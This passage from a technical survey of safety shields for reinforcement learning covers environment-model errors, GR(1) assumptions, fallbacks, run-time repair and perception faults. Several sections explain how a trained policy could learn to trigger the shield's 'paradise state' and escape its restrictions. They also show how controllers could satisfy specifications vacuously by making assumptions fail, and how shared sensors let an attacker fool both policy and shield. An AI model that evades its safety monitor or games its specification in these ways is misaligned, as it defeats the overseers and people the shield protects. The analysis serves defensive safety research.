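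The other three experiments of 2018 used different learners and tasks. The simulated car, which learned with a neural network, was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it learned faster and never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of its two rules without changing the learner's performance. In the water tank, two table-based algorithms found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

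A 2025 survey by Koenighofer and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM* added two drone demonstrations. Both use grid worlds and combine pre-shields with a standard neural learning algorithm. In one, a drone must deliver a parcel without hitting buildings or a second drone, and the shield is built on the assumption that the second drone is trying to hit the first. On average over five runs, the shielded learner reached its final reward much faster than the unshielded learner, with no violations. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

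The other demonstration adds wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. Koenighofer and colleagues compared an unshielded drone with three whose shields limited the probability of a crash within 20 steps to a threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. The drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also flew between them, at a slightly greater distance. These two learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone and the one with threshold 0, which had to fly around a building.

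The result for threshold 0 shows that a strict shield can lower the final reward even when its model is exact. Koenighofer and colleagues also warn that shields can slow learning, because overriding a learner's actions can limit exploration and because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps it generalize.

The 2026 MiniGrid experiments, also averaged over five runs, show the same pattern with tools that other researchers can easily use. In one world, the agent crosses tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded learners earned a high reward early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

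In another world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The unshielded learner never learned to avoid capture effectively. With threshold 0, the shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield guarded against any move it could make. The guarantee applied because the model allowed the patrol.

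## What the guarantee says when the environment model is wrong

In the shielded-training experiments, the simulators behaved as the shields' models allowed. A shield on a real tank or car depends on the same fit, because its safety guarantee is the conclusion of an argument:

- Whenever the environment behaves as the model allows, no trace of the shielded policy violates the specification.
- The real environment behaves as the model allows on every trace that the shielded policy produces.
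- Therefore, no trace of the shielded policy violates the specification.

Synthesis proves that if the environment fits the model, the shielded controller meets its specification, whatever the learned policy. It cannot prove that the real environment fits the model, because it takes the model as an input.

Shields that do not come from finite games have guarantees of the same form. In the simplest example in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a train may accelerate only if it could still stop before a given point afterwards. The safety proof uses the formula v²/2B for the stopping distance, where v is the train's speed and B is its braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the distance is 200 metres. On a track that falls 2 metres in every 100, gravity cancels about a fifth of the braking, and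 the train needs about 249 metres. The proof is correct, but only for level track. Feng and colleagues then add the slope to the model, with bounds that the shield tightens as it gathers measurements.

### When the labels contradict the model

In the tank's game, any behaviour that contradicts the environment model leads to a single state, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the "paradise state". Play never leaves this state, and the system wins every play that reaches it. Without some such rule, the tank's shield would have to prevent an overflow even if 50 litres could pour in within a second, which no controller can do.

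The rule also means that the shield stops restricting the controller after a contradiction. The paradise state is in the winning region and every action in it leads back to it, so a pre-shield allows all actions at every later step, whatever the labels are, and a post-shield lets every proposal through. This is consistent with the correctness proof, which shows only that no violation comes before a contradiction.

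Suppose the tank's valve lets in 3 litres a second, but the model allows at most 2. The level is 93 litres, the valve has been closed for a long time, and nobody is drawing water. The shield allows the policy to open the valve because three seconds at 2 litres a second would raise the level only to 99 litres. If the policy then keeps the valve open, the following happens.

| Seconds after opening | Level in litres | Readings that the model allows | Actions that the shield allows |
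|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | – | Open, stay closed |
| 1 | 96 | 93 to 95 | Stay open, close |
| 2 | 99 | None, after the earlier contradiction | Stay open, close |
| 3 | Overflow | None | All |

The first reading after the valve opens contradicts the model two seconds before the tank overflows. A shield that received only the three coarse labels would get no warning, because the label would stay "1 to 99" until the tank overflowed.

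At 96 litres the policy could still prevent the flood by closing the valve. That would break the valve rule, so no action at this point satisfies the whole specification. Most owners would rather wear out a valve than flood a building, but the specification does not rank the two violations. Training is also little help to a policy trained behind a pre-shield, because an active shield allows only "stay open" one second after the valve opens, so the policy has never tried closing the valve then.

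### How the policy determines whether the error matters

With an inflow of 3 litres a second, the correct limit for opening the valve is 90 litres, so the shield's limit of 93 is wrong only at readings of 91, 92 and 93. A policy that never lets the level rise above 80 never opens the valve at those readings. For example, it might open the valve at 71 and close it three seconds later at 80, and the tank would never overflow.

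Even this policy loses its shield. The first time it opens the valve at 71 litres while nobody is drawing water, the next reading is 74, but the model allows at most 73. From then on the shield permits every action, including those unrelated to the inflow. If the policy tends to close the valve at 3 litres, which the shield used to correct, the tank can now run dry. An operator who counts only overflows would see none and might not notice that the shield had stopped working.

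The error can also remain hidden. If people draw 1 litre a second during the refill, the level rises by 2 litres a second, which the model allows. Starting from 93, the readings are 95, 97 and 99, and the shield makes the policy close the valve in time. The model has the wrong inflow, but this trace fits the model, so the guarantee holds for this trace. Tests during busy hours could therefore pass every time even though the same policy could flood the building at night.

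The reward determines whether the policy refills at 71 litres or at 93, and it depends on how the heater's energy consumption varies with the water level. If the heater runs most efficiently when the tank is half full, the policy earns no extra reward by going near the faulty limit. If the heater runs more efficiently the fuller the tank is, the best policy under the shield refills at 93 litres, the highest level at which the shield allows refilling.

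The designer can safely leave the heater out of an otherwise correct model. But if the model has the wrong inflow, the heater affects whether the tank overflows, because it determines where the policy keeps the water level.

The same thing can happen wherever a shield blocks actions that would earn a higher reward. The best shielded policy then operates at the limit of what the shield allows, where a small error in the model matters most. Tests of one policy are therefore weak evidence about another policy with the same shield. If the energy price changes and the operator retrains the policy, the new policy may move from 71 litres to 93.

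Training can even favour reaching the paradise state. In the MDP that combines the environment and the shield, let V(s, g) be the highest expected return from real state s when the shield is in game position g. In the paradise state the policy can do everything that it could do behind an active shield, along with everything that the shield would have blocked. So

V(s, paradise) ≥ V(s, g) for every position g,

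and the difference is positive if some blocked behaviour would earn more.

Suppose switching the valve every second saved energy. If the model were correct, the shield would always prevent this. But in the tank with the faster inflow, one refill at a quiet time permanently removes the restriction, so a policy trained on the real tank gets more reward if it refills at quiet times. Training reinforces whatever increases reward, so the policy can learn this habit without any intention to escape the shield.

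### Assumptions and guarantees

A similar problem arises in synthesis without learning. Many specifications have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the guarantees of the system hold". Such an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making an assumption fail.

Researchers have studied this mainly for GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL. A GR(1) specification has the form

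(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₙ).

The assumptions are on the left and the guarantees on the right. On each side, θ constrains the first step, ρ constrains every pair of consecutive steps, and each J or K is a condition that must hold infinitely often. The fragment covers safety and a common type of liveness. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, state that the complexity of synthesis is singly exponential in the number of Boolean variables, compared with doubly exponential for full LTL.

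Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from GR(1) specifications. In one example, a mine pump must run in the step after the water is high and be off in the step after a sensor detects methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off in the next step. Georgescu and colleagues point out that the original specification then leaves the shield's behaviour undefined, and their method rewrites the specification while the system runs.

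In the mine, the environment breaks the assumption by itself, but a controller can also make an assumption false. The user guide for Spectra Tools, a set of programs for GR(1) synthesis, has an example in which a vehicle carries cargo between stations. The specification assumes that the vehicle is at a station again and again, and that a vehicle away from a station stays away from it while the motor is stopped. Suppose the guarantee is that the vehicle delivers cargo again and again. The controller can drive away from a station, stop the motor and never start it again. The vehicle then never reaches another station, which makes the first assumption false. The implication from the assumptions to the guarantee is therefore true, and the controller meets its specification without delivering anything.

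Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare a controller that makes its own environment assumptions false to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one. Ehlers and colleagues synthesized such a controller for a robot that had to patrol between two places on a grid, on the assumption that an obstacle in its way would eventually move. Unless the robot was already close to its goal, it trapped the obstacle in a corner, where the obstacle could no longer move away.

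### Strict implication

GR(1) tools usually replace plain implication with strict implication, under which the controller also loses if it violates a safety guarantee before the environment has violated a safety assumption. The tank's game follows this rule, so the controller loses if the tank overflows before the labels have contradicted the model.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the stricter rule with a server that must answer every request at the next step. The assumptions are that requests keep arriving and that the client never repeats a request before receiving an answer. Under plain implication, the server can withhold all answers, because the client must then either repeat its request or never send another, and both break an assumption. Strict implication rules this out, because the first missing answer violates a safety guarantee before the client has broken any assumption.

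If the server only has to answer eventually, withholding all answers is a winning strategy again. No finite delay violates the guarantee, so the controller never violates it first. For the same reason, strict implication does not stop the cargo vehicle from parking, since its obligation to deliver is also a liveness guarantee.

### Well-separation

The vehicle's specification goes wrong because the controller can force an assumption to fail. The assumptions are well-separated if no controller can do this from any reachable state.

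The words "from any reachable state" are important. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) require only that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. The vehicle's two assumptions pass this test, because an environment in which the vehicle is at a station at every moment, wherever it drives, satisfies both. In a real warehouse the vehicle sometimes leaves a station, and the controller can then force the failure by stopping the motor.

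*Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) argues for defining an assumption as a set of environment strategies instead of a set of traces. A set of traces specifies which runs are acceptable, but not which player is responsible for an unacceptable one. The published diagram of the water tank has a related flaw, because it lets the system win by violating the environment model.

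*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes a program that detects assumptions that are not well-separated and computes how a controller could force them to fail. The program also finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem. For the vehicle, these are the two above, out of five in the full example. Maoz and Ringert ran the program on 79 specifications and found that the problem is common.

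The designer still has to correct the assumptions. For the vehicle, it is enough to assume that, infinitely often, the vehicle is at a station or its motor is stopped. Parking then satisfies the assumption, so the controller can no longer avoid delivering by parking. But Ehlers and colleagues warn that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, and that writing them all by hand defeats the purpose of synthesis.

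### Controllers that leave the assumptions satisfiable

One can require more of the controller instead of changing the specification. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) calls a strategy non-conflicting if, after every finite history the strategy allows, the environment can still satisfy its liveness assumptions.

One example is a maze with three columns and two rows. One robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again, and a second robot, which acts as the environment, must do the same with the other two corners. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so both robots have to pass through the middle column. A standard GR(1) tool produced a strategy in which the first robot can park in the middle column forever if the second does not move immediately. The second robot then cannot visit both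 its corners. This violates the assumption that it keeps visiting them, so the first robot no longer has to visit its own. With a non-conflicting strategy, the first robot waits for the second to pass and then continues to its own corner.

No ordinary specification can express this requirement, because a single trace in which the second robot never reaches its corner does not show whether the controller's strategy blocked the robot or left the way open. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the standard algorithm, which marks a state as winning if the controller can keep the assumption false from there. Their version also requires a path from that state to the controller's goal.

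This difference matters for shields because those of Georgescu and colleagues block an action only if it leads out of the winning region. Suppose the cargo vehicle can drive down a one-way ramp into a yard without stations. The assumption that the vehicle keeps reaching stations must fail there, so the standard algorithm includes the yard in the winning region. The shield then lets the policy drive the vehicle down the ramp, although the vehicle can never deliver anything again. The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues excludes the yard.

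Finding a non-conflicting strategy does not raise the worst-case complexity for algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once, but it takes longer in practice. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds and returned a strategy with 64 states that blocked the other robot. The non-conflicting strategy took 201 seconds and had 5,799 states. Much of the difference arises because the smaller strategy does not carry out the task. When Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot jump over the first, so that it could not be blocked, the standard strategy needed 3,926 states.

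Ehlers and colleagues modified GR(1) synthesis so that, at every point in an execution, some continuation satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert later synthesized controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would allow it, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024).

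All these methods rely on the model to determine what the environment could do. Majumdar and colleagues give an example of how this can fail, in which the second robot must return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The model does not include the battery, so a strategy that leaves only the way to the upper right open counts as non-conflicting, although it keeps the robot from its goal.

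### When the environment breaks the assumption

These changes to synthesis make no difference for a safety shield like the tank's. The assumption about the inflow is well-separated, because no valve setting forces more than 2 litres a second through it. The assumption fails because the designer had the wrong flow rate for the valve. Majumdar and colleagues also ran their algorithm on three benchmarks without liveness conditions, and for every realizable specification it returned the same strategy as the standard algorithm.

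Bloem and colleagues argue that a good system should meet four goals. It should be correct when the assumptions hold, satisfy the guarantees as well as possible when the assumptions fail, keep trying when success is possible but not certain, and help the environment keep the assumptions. They compared eleven approaches and found none that meets all four goals. Plain implication meets only the first. In one of their examples, a flight control system has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, a synthesized controller may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification.

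One remedy they discuss is to add recovery transitions, which let the controller resume normal operation after a broken assumption if it can still meet its guarantees. The tank's shield could do this by restarting the game from the current reading and valve state instead of entering the paradise state. When the policy opens the valve at 71 litres and the next reading is 74, the shield would resume well inside the winning region and keep protecting the tank from running dry. If the policy opens the valve at 93, the next reading is 96, and both actions lead out of the winning region. From 91, the next two readings are 94 and 97, both within the shield's limits, but the tank is full one second later.

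Another remedy is to plan for a limited number of violations. A controller is k-resilient if it meets its guarantees as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without any. If a violation for the tank is one second in which 3 litres flow in instead of 2, a shield that tolerates one violation per refill would forbid opening the valve above 92 litres, since 92 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 99. But a valve that always lets in 3 litres a second causes three violations in every refill, so a refill that starts at 92 litres still overflows the tank. Tolerating all three violations lowers the limit to 90 litres, which is the limit the designer would have obtained from a model with the correct inflow.

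## Whether a policy can be kept within the assumed model

A shield can keep a policy inside the part of the model that engineers have tested, but it cannot make the environment behave as the model assumes there. The model allows the policy to take any action, so only the environment's behaviour can violate the model's assumptions. The policy affects only which of the model's errors matter. In the tank example, the policy never let the level rise above 80 litres, so any errors in the model above that level did not matter.

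### Restricting the policy to a tested region

Suppose engineers have measured the tank's flows only at levels up to about 80 litres. They can add the rule "the reading never exceeds 80" to the specification and solve the safety game again. The new shield lets the policy open the valve at readings up to 74 instead of 93, and keep it open at readings up to 78 instead of 97. The lower limits stay the same.

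The new guarantee requires the tank to obey the model only in seconds that start with a reading from 1 to 80. If the run starts in the new winning region, the tank obeys the model in the first second, so the shield can choose an action that keeps the game in that region. The next second then also starts with a reading from 1 to 80, and the argument repeats. The tank's behaviour above 80 litres doesn't matter, because the level never gets there.

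A shield can enforce such a boundary only if its labels distinguish the states on either side. The three coarse labels from the first section give 79 and 81 litres the same label. The boundary may also depend on something that no sensor measures. If the engineers tested the valve only at normal mains pressure and the tank has no pressure gauge, the shield cannot detect when the system has left the tested conditions.

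The system must also have a winning strategy for staying inside the region. If the engineers tested the flows only by day, a controller with a clock could detect the boundary, but no controller could prevent nightfall. Keeping the valve closed all night would not help, because people drawing 1 litre a second would empty even a full tank in 100 seconds. A tested region with fewer than seven consecutive readings is also too narrow, because it leaves no room for a refill, just as the 7-litre tank was too small for any shield.

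Finally, the model must hold right up to the boundary, because the shield uses the model to work out how to stay inside. If the valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2, a refill that starts at 74 litres can end at 83. Tests make such an error less likely but don't rule it out. If none of 1,000 test refills exceeds 2 litres a second, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would do so under the same conditions. That figure does not apply to other conditions, such as quiet nights if the tests were run during busy hours.

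The restriction reduces the reward if the heater runs best with a full tank. But it leaves about 20 litres between the boundary and an overflow, which gives the system time to respond when a reading contradicts the model.

### Unknown quantities with bounds

A designer who does not know a quantity can leave it unknown in the model and assume only limits on it. Feng and colleagues build shields of this kind, and define exactly which environments their guarantee covers. They call an environment compatible if one can map its states to the model's states and assign true values to the unknowns so that two conditions hold:

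- If the current state satisfies the safety invariant and the shield allows the action, every next state that can really occur is also possible in the model.
- Sensor errors follow the probability distributions stated in the model.

The proof shows that the safety invariant holds at every step, so the invariant plays the role of the winning region. Compatibility places no requirements on the model outside the invariant or after forbidden actions, just as the restricted tank shield places none on it above 80 litres.

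In the train example, the unknown is a function f(x), the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. The designer assumes that f never exceeds a limit F and changes by at most k per metre. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second squared on level track, and F is 0.5. On the steepest permitted slope, it needs 20²/(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 400 metres to stop, and a shield that used only F would always have to reserve that distance.

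Measurements let the shield reserve a shorter stopping distance. Suppose k is 0.00025 and measurements show that f is at most 0.2 at the train's current position. The train can certainly stop within 400 metres, so f cannot exceed 0.2 + 400 × 0.00025 = 0.3 before it stops. The stopping distance is therefore at most 20²/(2 × 0.7), or about 286 metres.

The measurements are noisy, so a bound derived from them could be wrong. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound with a one in 100 million chance of error has to add 0.56 to a single measurement, which makes it useless compared with F. Averaging 100 measurements taken at the same place reduces the added amount to 0.056. Measurements from further away help less because the slope may have changed in between.

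Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop tightening, but the shield keeps using the existing ones. Feng and colleagues prove that in a compatible environment a run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could measure the same slope many times and keep only the most favourable result.

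The tests ran in simulation, with a budget of one in ten million per episode. The table gives averages over three training runs of 400,000 steps each. No crashes occurred with either type of shield.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with tightening bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on irregular slopes | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
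| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Tightening the bounds recovered most of the reward lost under fixed bounds. In the bridge task, the shield stops the robot from crossing the river until it has located the bridge, so with fixed bounds the robot could never cross. With tightening bounds, the policy learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The absence of crashes is weaker evidence, because the simulated environments were designed to be compatible. On a real railway, the guarantee would still depend on F, k, the equation of motion and the noise distribution.

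### Checking each transition against the model

A shield can also compare what happens with what its model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) takes the model used in a safety proof and automatically generates monitors that make this comparison, along with a proof that the monitors are correct. Its running example is a simpler water tank, in which the controller chooses the net flow f directly and chooses again within ε seconds. When the level is x and the capacity is m, the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε.

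Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 99 and ε is 2 seconds. The controller may then add at most 0.5 litres a second. One part of the monitor checks that the chosen flow respects this limit, and another checks that the resulting level matches the model. If the controller chose 0.5 and a second has passed, the level should be 99.5, so a reading of 99.7 contradicts the model. A model for real sensors would have to allow for some measurement error. If every transition passes both checks, the safety proof applies to the run so far, even if the model is wrong about situations that did not occur.

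The monitor can detect an error only after it affects the readings, when it may be too late to prevent a failure. In the previous section, people drawing 1 litre a second hid an inflow of 3 litres a second during a refill from 93 litres. If they stop drawing water when the reading is 97, the level rises by 3 litres in the next second and the tank is full, so the first reading that contradicts the model is the overflow.

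With the limit of 74, the same events give readings of 76, 78 and 81. The monitor detects the error with 19 litres to spare. Detection helps only if the system responds, because a shield that enters the paradise state after a contradiction would let the policy leave the valve open.

Mitsch and Platzer also use a prediction monitor, which checks whether an action will remain safe until the controller next runs. If the system may depart from its model, the monitor needs a limit on how far it can depart. Without that limit, the monitor can still trigger the earliest possible response, but nobody can prove that it will come in time.

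### Fallback actions and the Simplex architecture

Outside the winning region, the list of allowed actions is empty, so the designer has to specify what the system should do. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

This idea predates shields. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try out new control software without having to trust it. The new controller runs as long as a simple, well-understood controller could still recover from the current state. When the system gets too close to the limit of what the simple controller can recover from, that controller takes over. Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding back to this architecture. Mitsch and Platzer place their monitors in it, and in their version the simple controller also takes over when the readings contradict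 the model.

A fallback has its own assumptions. Suppose the tank's designer expects an inflow of at most 2 litres a second but is certain only that it never exceeds 8. A shield computed for 8 litres a second would let the policy open the valve at readings up to 75, since three seconds of inflow could add 24 litres. That shield is the least restrictive one that enforces the whole specification at every inflow up to 8 litres a second, so no combination of monitor and fallback that does the same can allow more.

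The fallback becomes useful when it may break the less important rule, the valve rule. Suppose it closes the valve at the first reading that contradicts the 2-litre model, even if the valve has been open for only a second. The main shield, which assumes 2 litres a second, can then let the policy open the valve at readings up to 87. Readings that fit the model can reach 91 two seconds later. If 8 litres then flow in during one second, the level ends just below 100, and the fallback closes the valve. The shield for 8 litres a second can then take over, and the system has broken the valve rule once instead of flooding the building. If a pipe bursts and 20 litres flow in within a second, this fallback fails too.

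In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer proposed a different response, called justified speculative control. The policy must choose a verified action unless the last transition contradicted the model. In that case it may choose any action, because the list of verified actions comes from a model that has just proved wrong. In the previous section's example, the shield's list at 96 litres excluded closing the valve, which was the only way to prevent the flood. The restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model again, whereas a shield in the paradise state never restores them.

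Their safety theorem covers only environments that the model describes accurately, so once the environment contradicts the model, safety depends on what the policy has learned. They tested a policy on a simulated car that had to follow another car. At each step, there was a 5% chance that the distance between the cars changed by 2 units in a way the model did not allow. After 100,000 training steps, the policy crashed from 5 of 12,848 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning. But it avoided crashes mostly by braking too much, and from 12,359 of the starting states it fell too far behind the car in front.

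Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the policy for returning to states that the model describes. When the chance of a disturbance was 50%, 34 starting states led to a crash with this reward, instead of 41 without it. They call these experiments preliminary, and the policy had experienced the disturbances during training. The tank policy from the previous section would be worse off, because its shield never let it try closing the valve early.

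### Repairing the specification at run time

A fallback deals with the emergency, but if the model is permanently wrong, the system also needs a new shield. The method of Georgescu and colleagues computes one while the system is running. A checker compares each observation with the assumptions of the GR(1) specification. When an observation contradicts them, the checker pauses the policy and starts a repair.

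The repair uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples. The learner weakens the assumptions until they allow the trace that just occurred, and a synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are not, the tool produces a counterstrategy, and the learner weakens the guarantees so that this counterstrategy no longer defeats them. The learner may have to repeat this several times.

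In the mine pump example, the repair removes the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The two pumping rules can then conflict, so the repaired specification requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have made the specification realizable, so logic alone does not determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the water rule because they judge pumping in methane to be highly dangerous.

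They trained policies in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it did not, with ten runs per method. A fixed shield enforced both rules wherever possible and let the policy's action through when they conflicted. Its success rate was 100% in training and 0% in the test. The repaired shield scored 100% in both, with slightly less reward (−765 compared with −747). A fixed controller synthesized from the repaired specification also succeeded every time, but its reward was only −1,018. Success here means satisfying the repaired rules, which the repaired shield enforces. No method could have satisfied the original ones.

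The other experiment used the submarine game Seaquest. The original specification assumed the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, it used two per step once the supply fell to 48 units. The fixed shield then failed in nearly every episode. The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out, because it allowed for either rate of use and gave up the goal of reaching some of the divers. Its average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the repaired specification from the start.

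The change came early enough for the repair to work. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the greatest depth of 92. At the faster rate of oxygen use, that takes 46 units, and it had 48. If the change had come at 30 units, a submarine at full depth would have run out of oxygen before surfacing, although the original shield would have classified it as safe.

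The soundness theorem for the repair guarantees only that the new specification is realizable and allows the trace that occurred, so it does not exclude such a loss. If no useful guarantee is still achievable, the procedure can weaken the guarantees until they require nothing, and the theorem still holds. The theorem also does not account for the time a repair takes. A simulator can be paused during a repair, but in a real mine the water keeps rising while the learner runs. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs could become slow for large specifications.

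Some assumptions cannot trigger a repair because no finite trace can contradict them. For example, to guarantee that high water always clears eventually, the mine's specification has to assume that methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps in a row. The checker can only warn that such a gap has not occurred for a long time. After any repair, the new shield relies on the weakened assumptions just as the old one relied on the originals. In Seaquest, it would fail if the submarine began to use three units per step at the wrong moment.

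### Whether a weaker model only moves the problem

All these methods replace one unproved model with another. The train's shield no longer relies on the track being level, but it still relies on a maximum slope, and the tank's fallback works only up to 8 litres a second. No method could avoid this completely. For example, if the model allowed any amount of water to flow in within a second, the tank's specification would be unrealizable.

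A weaker model is more likely to be true, because every environment that fits the stronger model also fits the weaker one. It is also often easier to check. To confirm that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second, engineers have to test the valve under every pressure and demand that may occur, whereas a limit of 8 litres a second might follow from the width of the pipe and the water company's maximum supply pressure. A shield that relies only on which transitions are possible, such as that of Anand and colleagues, keeps its guarantee when the transition probabilities change, as long as no new transition becomes possible.

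Weakening the assumption makes the shield more restrictive. If at most r litres flow into the tank each second, the policy may open the valve at readings up to 99 − 3r. This limit is 93 for the original model, 75 for 8 litres a second and 39 for 20. At 33 litres a second, no shield exists. The designer therefore has to assume a maximum inflow that somebody can check and that still leaves the policy enough freedom to do its job.

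Learning from data does not always make assumptions easier to check. An earlier method by Fulton and Platzer, which Feng and colleagues describe, starts with a finite list of possible models and discards those the observations contradict, but a correct model must be on the list. Other methods represent the unknown function by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Feng and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such a distribution are almost impossible to validate by experiment. A surveyor, by contrast, can measure a limit on how quickly a railway's slope changes.

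However, their own method adds an assumption. A shield that always reserves 400 metres for braking needs no information about the errors in slope measurements, while the shield that reserves 286 metres also needs those errors to be independent and to follow the stated distribution. If a sensor consistently reports slopes as less steep than they are, averaging more of its measurements reduces the shield's estimated uncertainty but leaves the stopping distance wrong.

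## When the shield misreads the state: perception, hidden information, continuous motion and delay

If the slope sensor reads too low, the train's shield applies correct equations of motion to the wrong slope. Any shield can fail this way, even with a correct environment model, because its guarantee assumes that the shield observes the full state accurately.

### One wrong label

A one-litre error is enough to flood the water tank. Suppose the level is exactly 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a long time, and nobody is drawing water. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, but a single reading is one litre too low, at 93. The model allows the level to fall from 94 to 93 while the valve is closed, so the reading raises no alarm and the shield lets the policy open the valve. Water then flows in at two litres per second, which the model also allows, and the tank is full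 after three seconds.

The next correct reading, 96, contradicts the model, which allows at most 95 after a reading of 93. But by then the valve is open, and the valve rule requires it to stay open. If the gauge always reads one litre low, the readings are 93, 95, 97 and 99, and the tank overflows without any reading contradicting the model.

If the designer knows that readings are wrong by at most one litre, the shield can treat a reading of 93 as 92, 93 or 94 and allow only actions that are safe at all three levels. The limit for opening the valve then falls to 92, and the limit for closing it rises from 4 to 5. A neural network that estimates the level from a camera image usually has no such error bound, because one unusual image can make its estimate wrong by any amount.

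### Fooling the policy and fooling the sensor

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) notes that small changes to the input, from noise or an attacker, can make even state-of-the-art learned agents react unexpectedly. A shield protects against this only if its labels stay correct.

For example, the tank's policy might use a camera image while the shield reads a float gauge. If tape stuck on the tank leads the policy to propose opening the valve at 96 litres, the gauge still reads 96 and the shield blocks the action. The correctness theorem covers this case because it holds for every policy.

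If the shield's labels come from the same camera that the policy uses, the tape might make the level look like 90 litres to both. The policy would then propose opening the valve, and the shield would approve. Shared inputs are common. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), for example, the agent and its shield receive the same sensor data.

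The environment model makes such an attack slightly harder. With the valve closed, readings can fall by at most one litre a second, so an attacker needs six seconds to lower them from 96 to 90 without contradicting the model. But if the shield has a paradise state, a single false reading that contradicts the model, such as 50 straight after 96, makes the shield allow every action from then on. A designer who expects tampering therefore needs a fallback that restricts the policy further when readings contradict the model.

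Giving the shield its own sensor is a more direct defence, and often a cheap one because a shield needs few labels. A float switch that trips at 94 litres is enough to enforce the limit for opening the valve, and tape in front of a camera does not affect it.

### From one guess to a set of guesses

When the shield must rely on a neural network for its labels, conformal prediction can replace the network's single estimate with a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

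A network can estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image by assigning a probability to each possible state. The standard method for turning these probabilities into a prediction set uses calibration images that were kept out of training and whose true states are known. Each image's score is one minus the probability the network gave to the true state, so bad mistakes have high scores. With 825 calibration images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 785th smallest score. The prediction set for a new image contains every state whose score would not exceed this threshold.

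If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 826. The chance that its rank is 785 or less is 785/826, or just over 95%. This requires only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. It holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network produces larger sets.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield from these sets. They first compute an ordinary shield for an aircraft whose true state is always available. This shield allows an action if the aircraft can still keep its probability of failure over the next few steps at or below a limit λ. Failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. For a prediction set S, the conformal shield allows only the actions that the ordinary shield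 allows in every state of the set:

allowed(S) = ⋂ allowed(s), over all s in S.

If S contains both the left edge, where the aircraft must turn right, and the right edge, where it must turn left, no allowed action remains.

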